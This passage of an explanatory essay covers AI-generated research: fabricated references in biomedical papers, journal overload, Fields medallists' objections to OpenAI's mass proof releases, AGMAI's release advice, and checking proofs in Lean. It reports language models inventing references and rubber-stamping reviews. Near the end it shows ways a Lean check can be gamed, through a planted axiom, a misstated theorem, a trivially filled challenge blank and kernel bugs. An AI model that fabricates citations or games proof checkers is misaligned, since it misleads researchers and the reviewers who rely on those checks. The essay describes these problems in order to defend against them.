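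Suchak and colleagues suspect that the increase comes partly from AI-assisted workflows and partly from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts and sell them to people who need publications. The counts cannot separate the two, and paper mills have a strong incentive to use AI. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* describes similar concerns about poor papers that use open genetic data to infer the causes of disease. Byrne and Stender (2025) report in *More science friction for less science fiction* that some journals have received more of these manuscripts than they could handle. Two major publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone. This saves reviewers' time but also excludes honest researchers with good questions that NHANES could answer.

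### References to papers that don't exist

It is easier to check whether a cited paper exists than to measure a paper's quality. Language models often invent references with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for these in about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their software looked up each reference's identifier, compared the record with the reference, and searched four databases for references that did not match. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

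Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. The system that flagged the references had a precision of 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven may be a false alarm, but a steady error of that size could not produce a tenfold rise. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have reached print. Topaz's team acknowledges that more paper-mill activity and changes in which journals the archive covers may also have contributed.

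Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much larger numbers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team used. Some real references fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so Zhao and colleagues took the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. For PubMed Central, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found in three years.

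The difference probably comes mostly from method. Topaz's team started from references that had an identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one. Zhao and colleagues could also count invented references without identifiers, but their figure is a statistical estimate and doesn't show which references are fake. If this explanation is right, one paper in 277 is a low estimate.

Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references failed to match. An author typically seems to have accepted a list of suggested references without looking all of them up. A fake reference therefore shows that nobody checked that part of the paper, but it doesn't prove that the paper's findings are wrong.

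Moderators and reviewers also missed most of these references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted, so the moderators were catching some of the worst papers. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references reached the site. arXiv can now suspend authors for a year over unchecked AI output (CERN Courier, 2026), but someone has to notice it first. Peer review caught an even smaller share. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

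Even specialists in language models miss invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference.

When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references ...*. In one of those papers, 18 of 30 references were fake, and some of the fakes had already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that doctors use to decide on treatment.

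### Why more bad submissions mean more bad publications

A journal can publish a larger share of unsound papers even if its reviewers work as well as before. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. If a journal receives 50 of each, they accept 40 sound papers and 10 unsound ones, so 80% of what it publishes is sound.

Now suppose the number of unsound submissions rises to 200 while the number of sound ones stays at 50. The sound share of submissions has fallen from 50% to 20%. Reviewers still accept 40 sound papers, but they also accept 40 of the unsound ones, and only half of what the journal publishes is sound. In general, if a fraction *p* of submissions is sound, the sound fraction of accepted papers is

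0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

These reviewers are four times as likely to accept a sound paper as an unsound one, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by four. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 1. To bring the share of accepted papers that are sound back to 80%, the reviewers would have to accept only 10 of the 200 unsound papers. Their error rate on unsound papers would have to fall from one in five to one in twenty while they reviewed two and a half times as many submissions.

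Reviewers' decisions are more likely to get worse as volume rises. If 50 of 250 submissions are sound, and tired reviewers accept 70% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones, they accept 35 sound papers and 60 unsound ones. The sound share of accepted papers then drops to 37%.

Nobody knows the real acceptance rates, and editors can change them. *Organization Science* has so far avoided publishing heavily AI-written work, mainly because its editors reject most of it before peer review. To do this, the journal increased its deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year as volunteers.

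Authors can also take a rejected paper elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues looked for manuscripts that *Organization Science* had rejected and found 1.9% of the most heavily AI-written ones in other journals, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI writing. None of the heavily AI-written ones had reached a selective journal. The comparison is tentative because the 1.9% is only about eight papers and many of the rejected manuscripts may still be under review. If the difference holds up, the literature will get worse first in journals with fewer editors available.

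### Delay and tired reviewers

A modest rise in submissions can cause a long delay if the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month and has just enough reviewers for them. If submissions rise by 42%, as they did at *Organization Science*, the backlog grows by 42 papers a month. After a year, about 500 papers are waiting, and a new one will wait five months before anyone reads it, even if it is sound. In mathematics, where the journal version already tends to appear more than a year after the preprint, this delay will most affect authors who need an accepted paper to apply for a job.

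Journals can shorten the queue by giving their current reviewers more papers or by recruiting new reviewers. Verma points out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing and already have too much to do. Gartenberg and colleagues fear that the best reviewers will eventually stop reviewing, leaving AI systems to assess papers that other AI systems wrote.

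By early 2026, more than 30% of the reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared different reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing were much harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. Less attention to data is a problem when some authors are submitting data they haven't checked. The AI-written reviews had no clear effect on the journal's decisions, perhaps because editors ignored them. An editor who ignores a review has to find another reviewer or judge the paper alone.

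Verma and colleagues tested models that make the recommendation themselves. They gave six OpenAI models 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference on language technology and the conference's instructions for reviewers. Four models accepted nearly everything, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. All six models are more than a year old, and nobody told them how selective to be, so current models with better instructions may do better. But a reviewer who accepts everything doesn't raise the share of sound papers, which in the example above would stay at 20%.

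Editors who can't rely on the writing or the reviews may turn to the author's name and university instead. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that this would undo some of the help AI has given newcomers and people who write in a second language. Both groups can now produce a well-written paper more easily, but they would be the first to suffer if editors stopped judging papers by their content.

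## Deciding whether, when and how many results to release

A group with hundreds of AI-generated results can publish them all at once, publish them in batches as people come to understand them, hold results back, or give researchers the model and let them look for results themselves.

Publishing at once gets each result to everyone who might need it, including people the group would never have thought to ask. Within two days of OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer had found a favorite trick of his in two of the proofs. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, a quite different subject. Sauer wrote that he could hardly think of two problems further apart in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. He is now an obvious person to explain both proofs,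 but a lab choosing its readers in advance could easily have missed him.

Mistakes also come to light sooner. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider repairs normal for mathematics at this level. The drawback is that specialists have to face all the results at once. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who works in probability, found that OpenAI claimed to have settled every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. He had expected to see a few of them on the list, but not "all at once" or "with such nonchalance."

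If the results were released in batches, each would come with someone who could answer questions about it, but the last ones would come out late. Suppose a mathematician needs a month to understand one of the 372 families in the October release, which is a guess and probably optimistic. The whole set would then take 31 years of work, or just over a year for thirty mathematicians working full-time. Meanwhile, other people would keep working on problems that already had answers.

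Most good reasons for holding a result back are temporary. The proof may need another check, or a doctoral student elsewhere may be a month away from proving the same theorem. Never releasing a proof wastes the time of everyone still looking for one.

A group can also publish its best theorems and leave out the rest, since a proof is valid however many others the model failed to find. But with statistical findings, such as those in the formulaic health papers, readers can't judge a significant result without knowing how many other tests the researchers ran. A group with such findings has to report its failed tests too, so it has much less freedom than a mathematician to choose how many results to release.

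### The Fields medallists' objection

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint statement. Tao (2026), who was one of them, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Only a few months earlier he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI, as Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists argue roughly as follows:

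1. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things. Solving problems is a means to that end, and a way of telling whether they are getting there.
2. When people solve a famous problem, they have certainly found new ideas, which others then spend years simplifying and teaching. Smaller problems help students develop their skills.
3. AI companies solve problems as a benchmark for their models. They often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.
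4. AI-generated ideas never become fully part of mathematics unless people develop them. If companies mass-produce "true/false" statements ever faster, they could destroy fertile ground instead of bringing new ideas to life.
5. The companies' push to solve problems therefore harms mathematics.

This argument can hold even if every proof is correct. But the medallists don't ask the companies to stop, and they don't say what a company should do with a proof it already has.

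Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) objects to treating understanding as the one proper goal. Some mathematicians value understanding because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he did not want to tell many mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. For someone who mainly wants to know the answer, a correct solution is worth having even before anyone can explain it well. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to its models but has never paid him.

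Gowers does accept that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by studying the differences between successive cubes. Without knowing it, he was working on a case that Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. He didn't prove the theorem, but he discovered a pattern in those differences that later helped him understand polynomials. A student can evidently learn from a problem that has already been solved, but can't publish the solution as a first paper, which matters a great deal to someone looking for a job.

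Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now solved by GPS. Nguyen is right that nobody understands everything they rely on, but a mathematician who uses a colleague's theorem can usually find somebody who understands it, and there may be no such person for a newly generated proof.

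The computational biologist Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the companies but disputes their picture of mathematics. The medallists describe students and ideas as the profession's most precious resources, which it nurtures "with great care". Pachter answers with the lives of people whose work underlies the study of Navier–Stokes and related equations. Juliusz Schauder taught high school because antisemitism kept him out of university posts. He later asked mathematicians abroad to help him escape the Nazis, but many declined, and the Germans murdered him. Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, was told early in her career that "people did not hire women". These cases make it hard to accept the medallists' description of their profession. They don't show that the companies' releases are harmless, since a profession that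 neglects its students can still suffer when outsiders make things worse for them.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, wanted the medallists to say more about incentives. Universities have long judged young mathematicians by their lists of papers, so he finds it strange to blame machines for efficiently producing what universities reward. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) concludes that mathematicians should work on hiring, publishing and training, over which they have far more control than over trillion-dollar companies.

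Calegari also gives a precedent for the worry about fertile ground. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a program to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. He declared the work complete in 1983, although others needed two more decades to finish one case. Interest in the subject then cooled, though rich questions remained. This partly supports the medallists, but people did all of that work, over many years. Mathematicians can apparently lose interest in a field once its famous problem is solved, whether people or AI solved it.

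András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to going further than the medallists and reserving certain problems for humans. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he asks what the public would think of cancer researchers who turned down a quick AI-generated cure because they valued the process of discovery. Excluding AI does harm if the problems matter to the public, and if they don't, it is hard to say why the public should pay anyone to study them.

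A problem may be valuable mainly for the theory people build while trying to solve it, even if the answer itself is worth little. But people can keep building that theory after they have seen a proof. Juhász has in mind proofs that people can read, so his argument is weaker for a proof like the 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis.

Pachter and Calegari share the medallists' complaint about badly written and badly credited papers. Juhász says he isn't excusing OpenAI's recent conduct, but adds that mathematicians were taking one another's ideas long before AI. A lab can therefore act on this complaint without deciding what mathematics is for.

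### The effect on early careers

Most of the people in this debate have secure jobs. To hear from those who don't, three doctoral students at MIT surveyed graduate students and postdocs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, report 268 responses, about 85% of them from graduate students, from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. The survey was open from September 17 to October 8, and colleagues shared it through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth.

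Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. More than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

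The written answers give examples of this. One respondent had lost a moderately important result to another group that used AI, and had also published write-ups of AI-discovered proofs that looked good on a CV but was not proud of them. Another respondent's first paper came from a simple, tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could do that calculation today, but the respondent learned a lot from it and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. This is the medallists' point about training. It applies more to modest problems than to famous ones, so a lab that releases hundreds of modest results may harm training more than one that proves the Riemann hypothesis.

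Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check, and it has clear limits as evidence. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question behind the 69.9% figure asked only about the direction of change, so a fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. The question also didn't mention AI, although the one before it did, so some people may have been thinking about funding or family. The answers record intentions, and it will take years to learn how many of these people leave.

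The survey can't separate the effect of releases from the effect of AI in general, which is its biggest gap for a lab deciding what to release. Almost everyone answered before the October 6 release. Holding back proofs will not help young mathematicians much if they are discouraged because the models exist, but a different release policy might help if they are discouraged because companies keep announcing solutions to the problems they work on.

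### AGMAI's advice

The medallists' statement prompted OpenAI to approach several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's website, the mathematicians decided, with the company's agreement, to form an independent group instead and invite others to join. AGMAI's nine members include Gowers, who had refused to sign the statement, and Martin Hairer, who had signed it. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the large set of results it said its internal model had produced.

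In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the group's members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He concedes that nine people can't represent the whole profession, and that companies may ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. But he felt that mathematicians who refused to explain how to release results properly could hardly complain about bad releases. By then nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed a statement calling for urgent action, and he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk. One reader, Jérôme Buzzi, replied that companies with any interest in academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to help them.

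AGMAI asked the mathematical community what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, the group says that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be well under half, and people who fill in an open form usually feel strongly, so the replies are useful feedback but don't establish what most mathematicians think.

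The group bases its advice on three principles. A lab that produces significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. A lab that releases results people don't yet understand must take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand them, and should help pay for that work. Mathematicians should lead that work, without direction from the lab.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* opens, however, with a request that labs stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. This is consistent with its request to publish results quickly, which applies only if a lab has produced results anyway.

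Both requests also aim to limit the gap in knowledge that can open when only one company can run a model. That company can learn the answer to a question while everyone else is still working on it. Leaving the question alone prevents the gap. If the company already has the answer, publishing it closes the gap sooner than keeping it secret would.

A quick release brings a company attention, which is one reason to test famous problems. AGMAI asks labs not to use results as marketing, but a company can hardly announce a solution to Navier–Stokes without getting publicity. A company can also follow the advice about releasing results, ignore the request to stop, and still mention that it consulted mathematicians.

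The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians launched in September, accused OpenAI of doing this. AHM (2026) said the October 6 release ignored the central premise of AGMAI's position, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The charge is only partly fair to that release, because OpenAI had resolved more than 100 of the problems before AGMAI made its request on September 29. It fits OpenAI's later work better, because the company's models found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, almost three weeks after the request.

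AGMAI has also objected to a delay that the specialists wanted. On October 27, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on Mastodon, quoted the group's new request to immediately release a result for which OpenAI had asked outside scientists to lead the work. The quoted passage doesn't name the result, but it fits the quantum field theory proofs, whose text the physicists had decided to hold back while they wrote their own account. AGMAI expressed great respect for these scientists but wanted understanding to develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, which was now complete, so the group saw no scientific reason to wait longer.

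AGMAI has the stronger argument. The physicists could have written the same account with the raw proof already public, and other physicists could have started working on the proof too. They would have risked someone else explaining it first, but that would hardly have harmed physics as a whole.

#### Results that someone understands, and results that nobody does

AGMAI bases the choice of procedure on whether a person understands the paper. A mathematician who fully understands the paper and takes responsibility for it should follow the ordinary route of preprint, journal and talks, even if a model found the proof. If nobody understands the paper yet, the lab should follow a separate procedure, keeping fuller records and supporting the people who will study it.

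This would also protect referees. A lab could generate a thousand proofs in a month, but it would submit to journals only those that a person was ready to answer for, so the number of submissions would depend on how fast people can learn the arguments.

The rule is harder to apply to a paper that someone understands apart from one lemma. AGMAI asks for full understanding before a paper takes the ordinary route, and that seems right, because the author could not answer a referee's questions about the lemma. A lab may also be tempted to find an employee who will claim to understand a paper after a quick reading. Talks are a good safeguard, since an audience of specialists can usually tell within an hour whether the speaker understands the paper.

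### Giving researchers the model

A lab could meet AGMAI's request about proprietary models by opening them to other scientists. According to the mathematician Capucci (2026), the group says labs would help mathematics more if they "just gave equitable access to frontier models to all mathematicians". Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, thinks the aim is to avoid a hierarchy in world science with those who have the best models at the top.

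Mathematicians who have access to the model can choose the problems themselves, stop it halfway, ask why a step works, and drop a line of attack that teaches them nothing. Someone is then more likely to understand the result, so it can follow the ordinary route to publication. Access also lets outsiders test a company's claims. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the team behind First Proof, before its second round, demanded access and transparency from any company that wanted to take part. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had tried about 4,000 problems for the October release, but researchers objected that the model was closed.

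Giving everyone access would still not make it equal if people had to pay for it. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. In the early-career survey, 62% of the 181 people who said how they paid for AI subscriptions used their own money. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan. One respondent feared that the job market would become a class struggle between those who can afford the strongest models and those who can't. *The AI dissenter viewpoint* adds that models are much better at some problems than at others, so people in different specialties may benefit very differently from the same subscription.

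Access would also increase the load on journals. If 10,000 mathematicians each wrote one extra paper a year with such a model, they would produce nearly fourteen times as many manuscripts as OpenAI released in October, and most would go to arXiv and to referees instead of to GitHub. Young researchers could still have their problems solved by someone else first. One survey respondent described a visiting graduate student who heard about a lab's unfinished work and privately sent the lab's head an AI-generated proof of one of the problems, which the lab had chosen to work on with little help from AI. A company can at least adopt a policy on which problems to leave alone, but thousands of separate users would find that much harder.

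For ordinary open problems, giving others access to the model still looks better than having a company work through a list alone, because more of the results will have someone to explain them. But access takes time to arrange, and a model that is good at mathematics may also be good at dangerous things. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that responsible deployment of these abilities mattered beyond mathematics and that the company was still working out how to do it. That is a reason to delay access, but not to keep ordinary proofs secret in the meantime.

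### Announcing a result without the proof

OpenAI announced on September 21 that it had solved about 100 problems, but gave no details until it published the proofs on October 6. During those fifteen days, a doctoral student who had spent three years on a problem could not tell whether to continue, quickly publish a partial result or change topics.

Estimating the odds would not have helped the student much. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement implied that the model solved 45% of the problems it tried, so the student might have concluded that their own problem had a nearly even chance of being solved. The October figures were 372 out of about 4,000, or roughly 9%, though the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. Averages also hide large differences between fields. Duminil-Copin found every one of his problems on the list, while Calegari thought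 the release had barely touched the central questions of the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory.

The early-career survey was open throughout those fifteen days, so this uncertainty may have caused some of the gloom in the responses, though Brandenberger and colleagues did not ask about the uncertainty.

A lab can avoid most of this harm by publishing a list of the problems it says it has solved along with the announcement. The list doesn't need polished proofs, and thousands of people can see at once that their own problem isn't on it. If the lab isn't confident enough in its proofs to name the problems, it would do better to wait until it is before announcing anything. An earlier announcement worries other mathematicians without telling them whether their work is affected, and it mostly benefits the lab.

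### Results that could help attackers

Publishing quickly is the wrong policy for a result that would let someone break into computers. Security researchers who find a flaw in software normally tell its maintainers privately, give them time, often 90 days, to fix it, and then publish the details. Users are safer if the fix comes out before the instructions for an attack.

AI has made it much easier to find security flaws than to fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some of the others may be recent, minor or already fixed without anyone updating the ledger, but maintainers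 cannot clear a backlog of thousands by a set deadline.

It makes sense for a lab to report the most dangerous software flaws first, send the rest no faster than maintainers can deal with them, and include a tested fix with each report. Batches are clearly better than a bulk release here, because a maintainer who receives 300 reports in a day may not get to the worst one for months. Publishing all the details after 90 days, even if the flaws aren't fixed, would give attackers a long list of working targets, but if the lab never published them, users wouldn't know which programs to avoid.

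A mathematical result could be harder to handle. Google could safely publish its November papers on factoring large numbers into primes, because they pose no practical threat to encryption. But if a model found a fast method, no single maintainer could repair the damage, and organizations around the world would need years to replace their encryption. The lab would have to warn standards bodies and the operators of major networks before publishing. It could factor large numbers of their choosing to prove that it had the method without revealing it.

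In that case the lab could be justified in announcing the result without details, because people would need to know that they should switch to other encryption. Attackers would also learn that a fast method exists and is worth looking for, so the lab should give the private warnings well before the announcement. It should also set a date for reviewing the delay and tell some outside experts the reason for it. Otherwise a company could cite security whenever it wanted to keep a result to itself.

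## Checking results by machine before release

A lab with hundreds of results to release can't have people read them all closely first. Lean can check the logic of mathematical proofs, though a person still has to confirm that each theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper. Statistical findings and protein designs have no equivalent of Lean, so a lab has to test them with reruns, new data and experiments.

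### What Lean checks

People and models usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands such as `simp` ("simplify") that work out the detailed steps. Lean assembles these steps into a complete record of the argument and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic. If a faulty tactic produces a bad step, the kernel rejects it. As noze points out, the check is the same whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

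When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and in any libraries the file imports. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. It therefore takes only two lines to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The kernel accepts this because the theorem does follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms riemann` exposes the trick by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, including any used in earlier lemmas. According to the reference manual for Lean, three of the axioms that may appear are standard and harmless:

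- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as hours on a clock that differ by 12.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Anything else on the list needs an explanation. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof has a gap. Lean users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and one `sorry` in a minor lemma leaves everything built on that lemma unproved. An editor can show blue check marks beside a theorem even if an earlier lemma contains `sorry`. If `Lean.trustCompiler` appears, part of the proof relies on running compiled code, so readers have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

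Most proofs also use Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The kernel checks the library's theorems, but not whether its definitions match what mathematicians mean by the words. The Lean community reviews Mathlib's definitions for this, but if a lab writes its own, someone else has to review them.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. In other words, for any number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. In Lean, with ∃ for "there exists" and ∧ for "and", this becomes:

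```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
  ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

Now suppose someone writes an arrow, meaning "implies", in place of the first "and":

```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
  ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

This version only requires a number *p* such that, *if* *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Choosing *p* = 0 always works, because zero is never greater than a natural number *n*, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The proof uses no facts about primes, but the kernel accepts it and the list of axioms contains nothing suspicious.

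A faulty definition is harder to spot because the theorem looks right. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. One definition, for polynomials with odd coefficients, originally required the coefficient of every power of *x* to be odd. A polynomial has finitely many terms, so all its higher coefficients are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been trivially true. In January 2026, members of the Lean community (2026) found a similar fault in an attempt to formalize the Navier–Stokes problem, where a solution could use an empty region of space.

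Firsching and colleagues have fixed 291 mismatches between statements in the collection and their sources. In 48% of them, the person writing the Lean version misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out an assumption. Another 35% came from quirks of Lean, such as its rule that 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. An audit of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Only three of these weakened the intended claim, which is the dangerous error for a lab announcing a theorem. Four others were impossible to prove, so they could not have led to a false announcement.

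Experts make these mistakes even when they work slowly. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers by hand, and reviewed each one. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, so a mismatch between a Lean statement and a paper can come from an error in the paper.

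At least one manuscript in OpenAI's October release differs from its Lean version. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanReviewBench* that the manuscript requires a geometric object to be two-dimensional, while the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in the repository. In general, a theorem becomes stronger if it drops an assumption and weaker if it drops part of its conclusion. To tell which applies here, a reader has to work out whether the missing condition is an assumption or part of the conclusion.

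*AIProver* (2026), on a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, gives a good procedure for comparing the English and Lean versions of a theorem. The reader goes through the English theorem clause by clause and finds the part of the Lean statement that corresponds to each object, assumption, "for every" or "there exists", and to the conclusion. Then the reader goes through the Lean statement and looks for anything that isn't in the English. People tend to skip this second pass, but it is the one that catches extra assumptions.

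*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a case that needed both kinds of check. The mathematician who wrote it asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper, and the work exposed gaps in the proof that several AI reviews had missed. The model repaired them, but a comparison with the manuscript eight days later showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that nobody had derived from those in the paper.

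Models can help with the comparison. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 examples from 18 Lean projects, including 110 examples that did not match their sources. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the examples correctly with a simple prompt and caught about 81% of the mismatches. A more structured prompt raised the share of mismatches caught to about 93%, but also raised the share of warnings that were false alarms from 12% to 28%. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because a related model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers and a person decided only the cases where its answer was uncertain.

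A correct verdict can come with a bad reason. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported a mismatch but dismissed its actual cause. It asserted that every number system of a certain finite kind can be made into a field, where subtraction is always possible. A system containing only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 1, is a counterexample, since nothing added to 1 gives 0. A lab that relies on these audits should have someone read the reasons as well as the verdicts.

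### Comparator and independent kernels

Readers also need to know that the lab proved the statement they approved, with the same definitions. Lean's manual recommends Comparator, which Anthropic used on its August result, for proofs from a source that might be trying to mislead, and puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in this category. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes how it works:

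1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator builds the lab's solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop the code from tampering with the rest of the computer.
3. It confirms that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every definition the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
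5. It runs the proof through the kernel again and, if the user chooses, through a second kernel called nanoda.

If the challenge file contains the faulty twin prime statement, Comparator will confirm that the lab has proved the faulty statement. Some challenges leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, and these need extra care. Suppose the solver must supply a statement X and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the solver can set X to the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step.

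The best challenge file is one that somebody else wrote before the proof existed. For its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only technical details such as notation. That makes it hard to argue that the company tailored the formal statement to what it could prove. It doesn't settle the complaint that OpenAI promised something stronger in its first announcement. The Lean theorem covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, both for a fluid with an outside force acting on it.

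If no such statement exists, the lab can at least keep its theorem statements separate from its proofs. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) offers a template with a separate folder for the statements and scripts that automatically compare the proofs with them. A specialist can then approve the statements without reading the proofs.

The second kernel guards against bugs in the first. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that would have let a malicious program get a false theorem past the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol did not affect Comparator, but the one Ramana Kumar found did. Nanoda did not have the bug Kumar found, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

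A bug outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof with blue check marks beside it. A bug in a Lean function for cutting up text made this possible.

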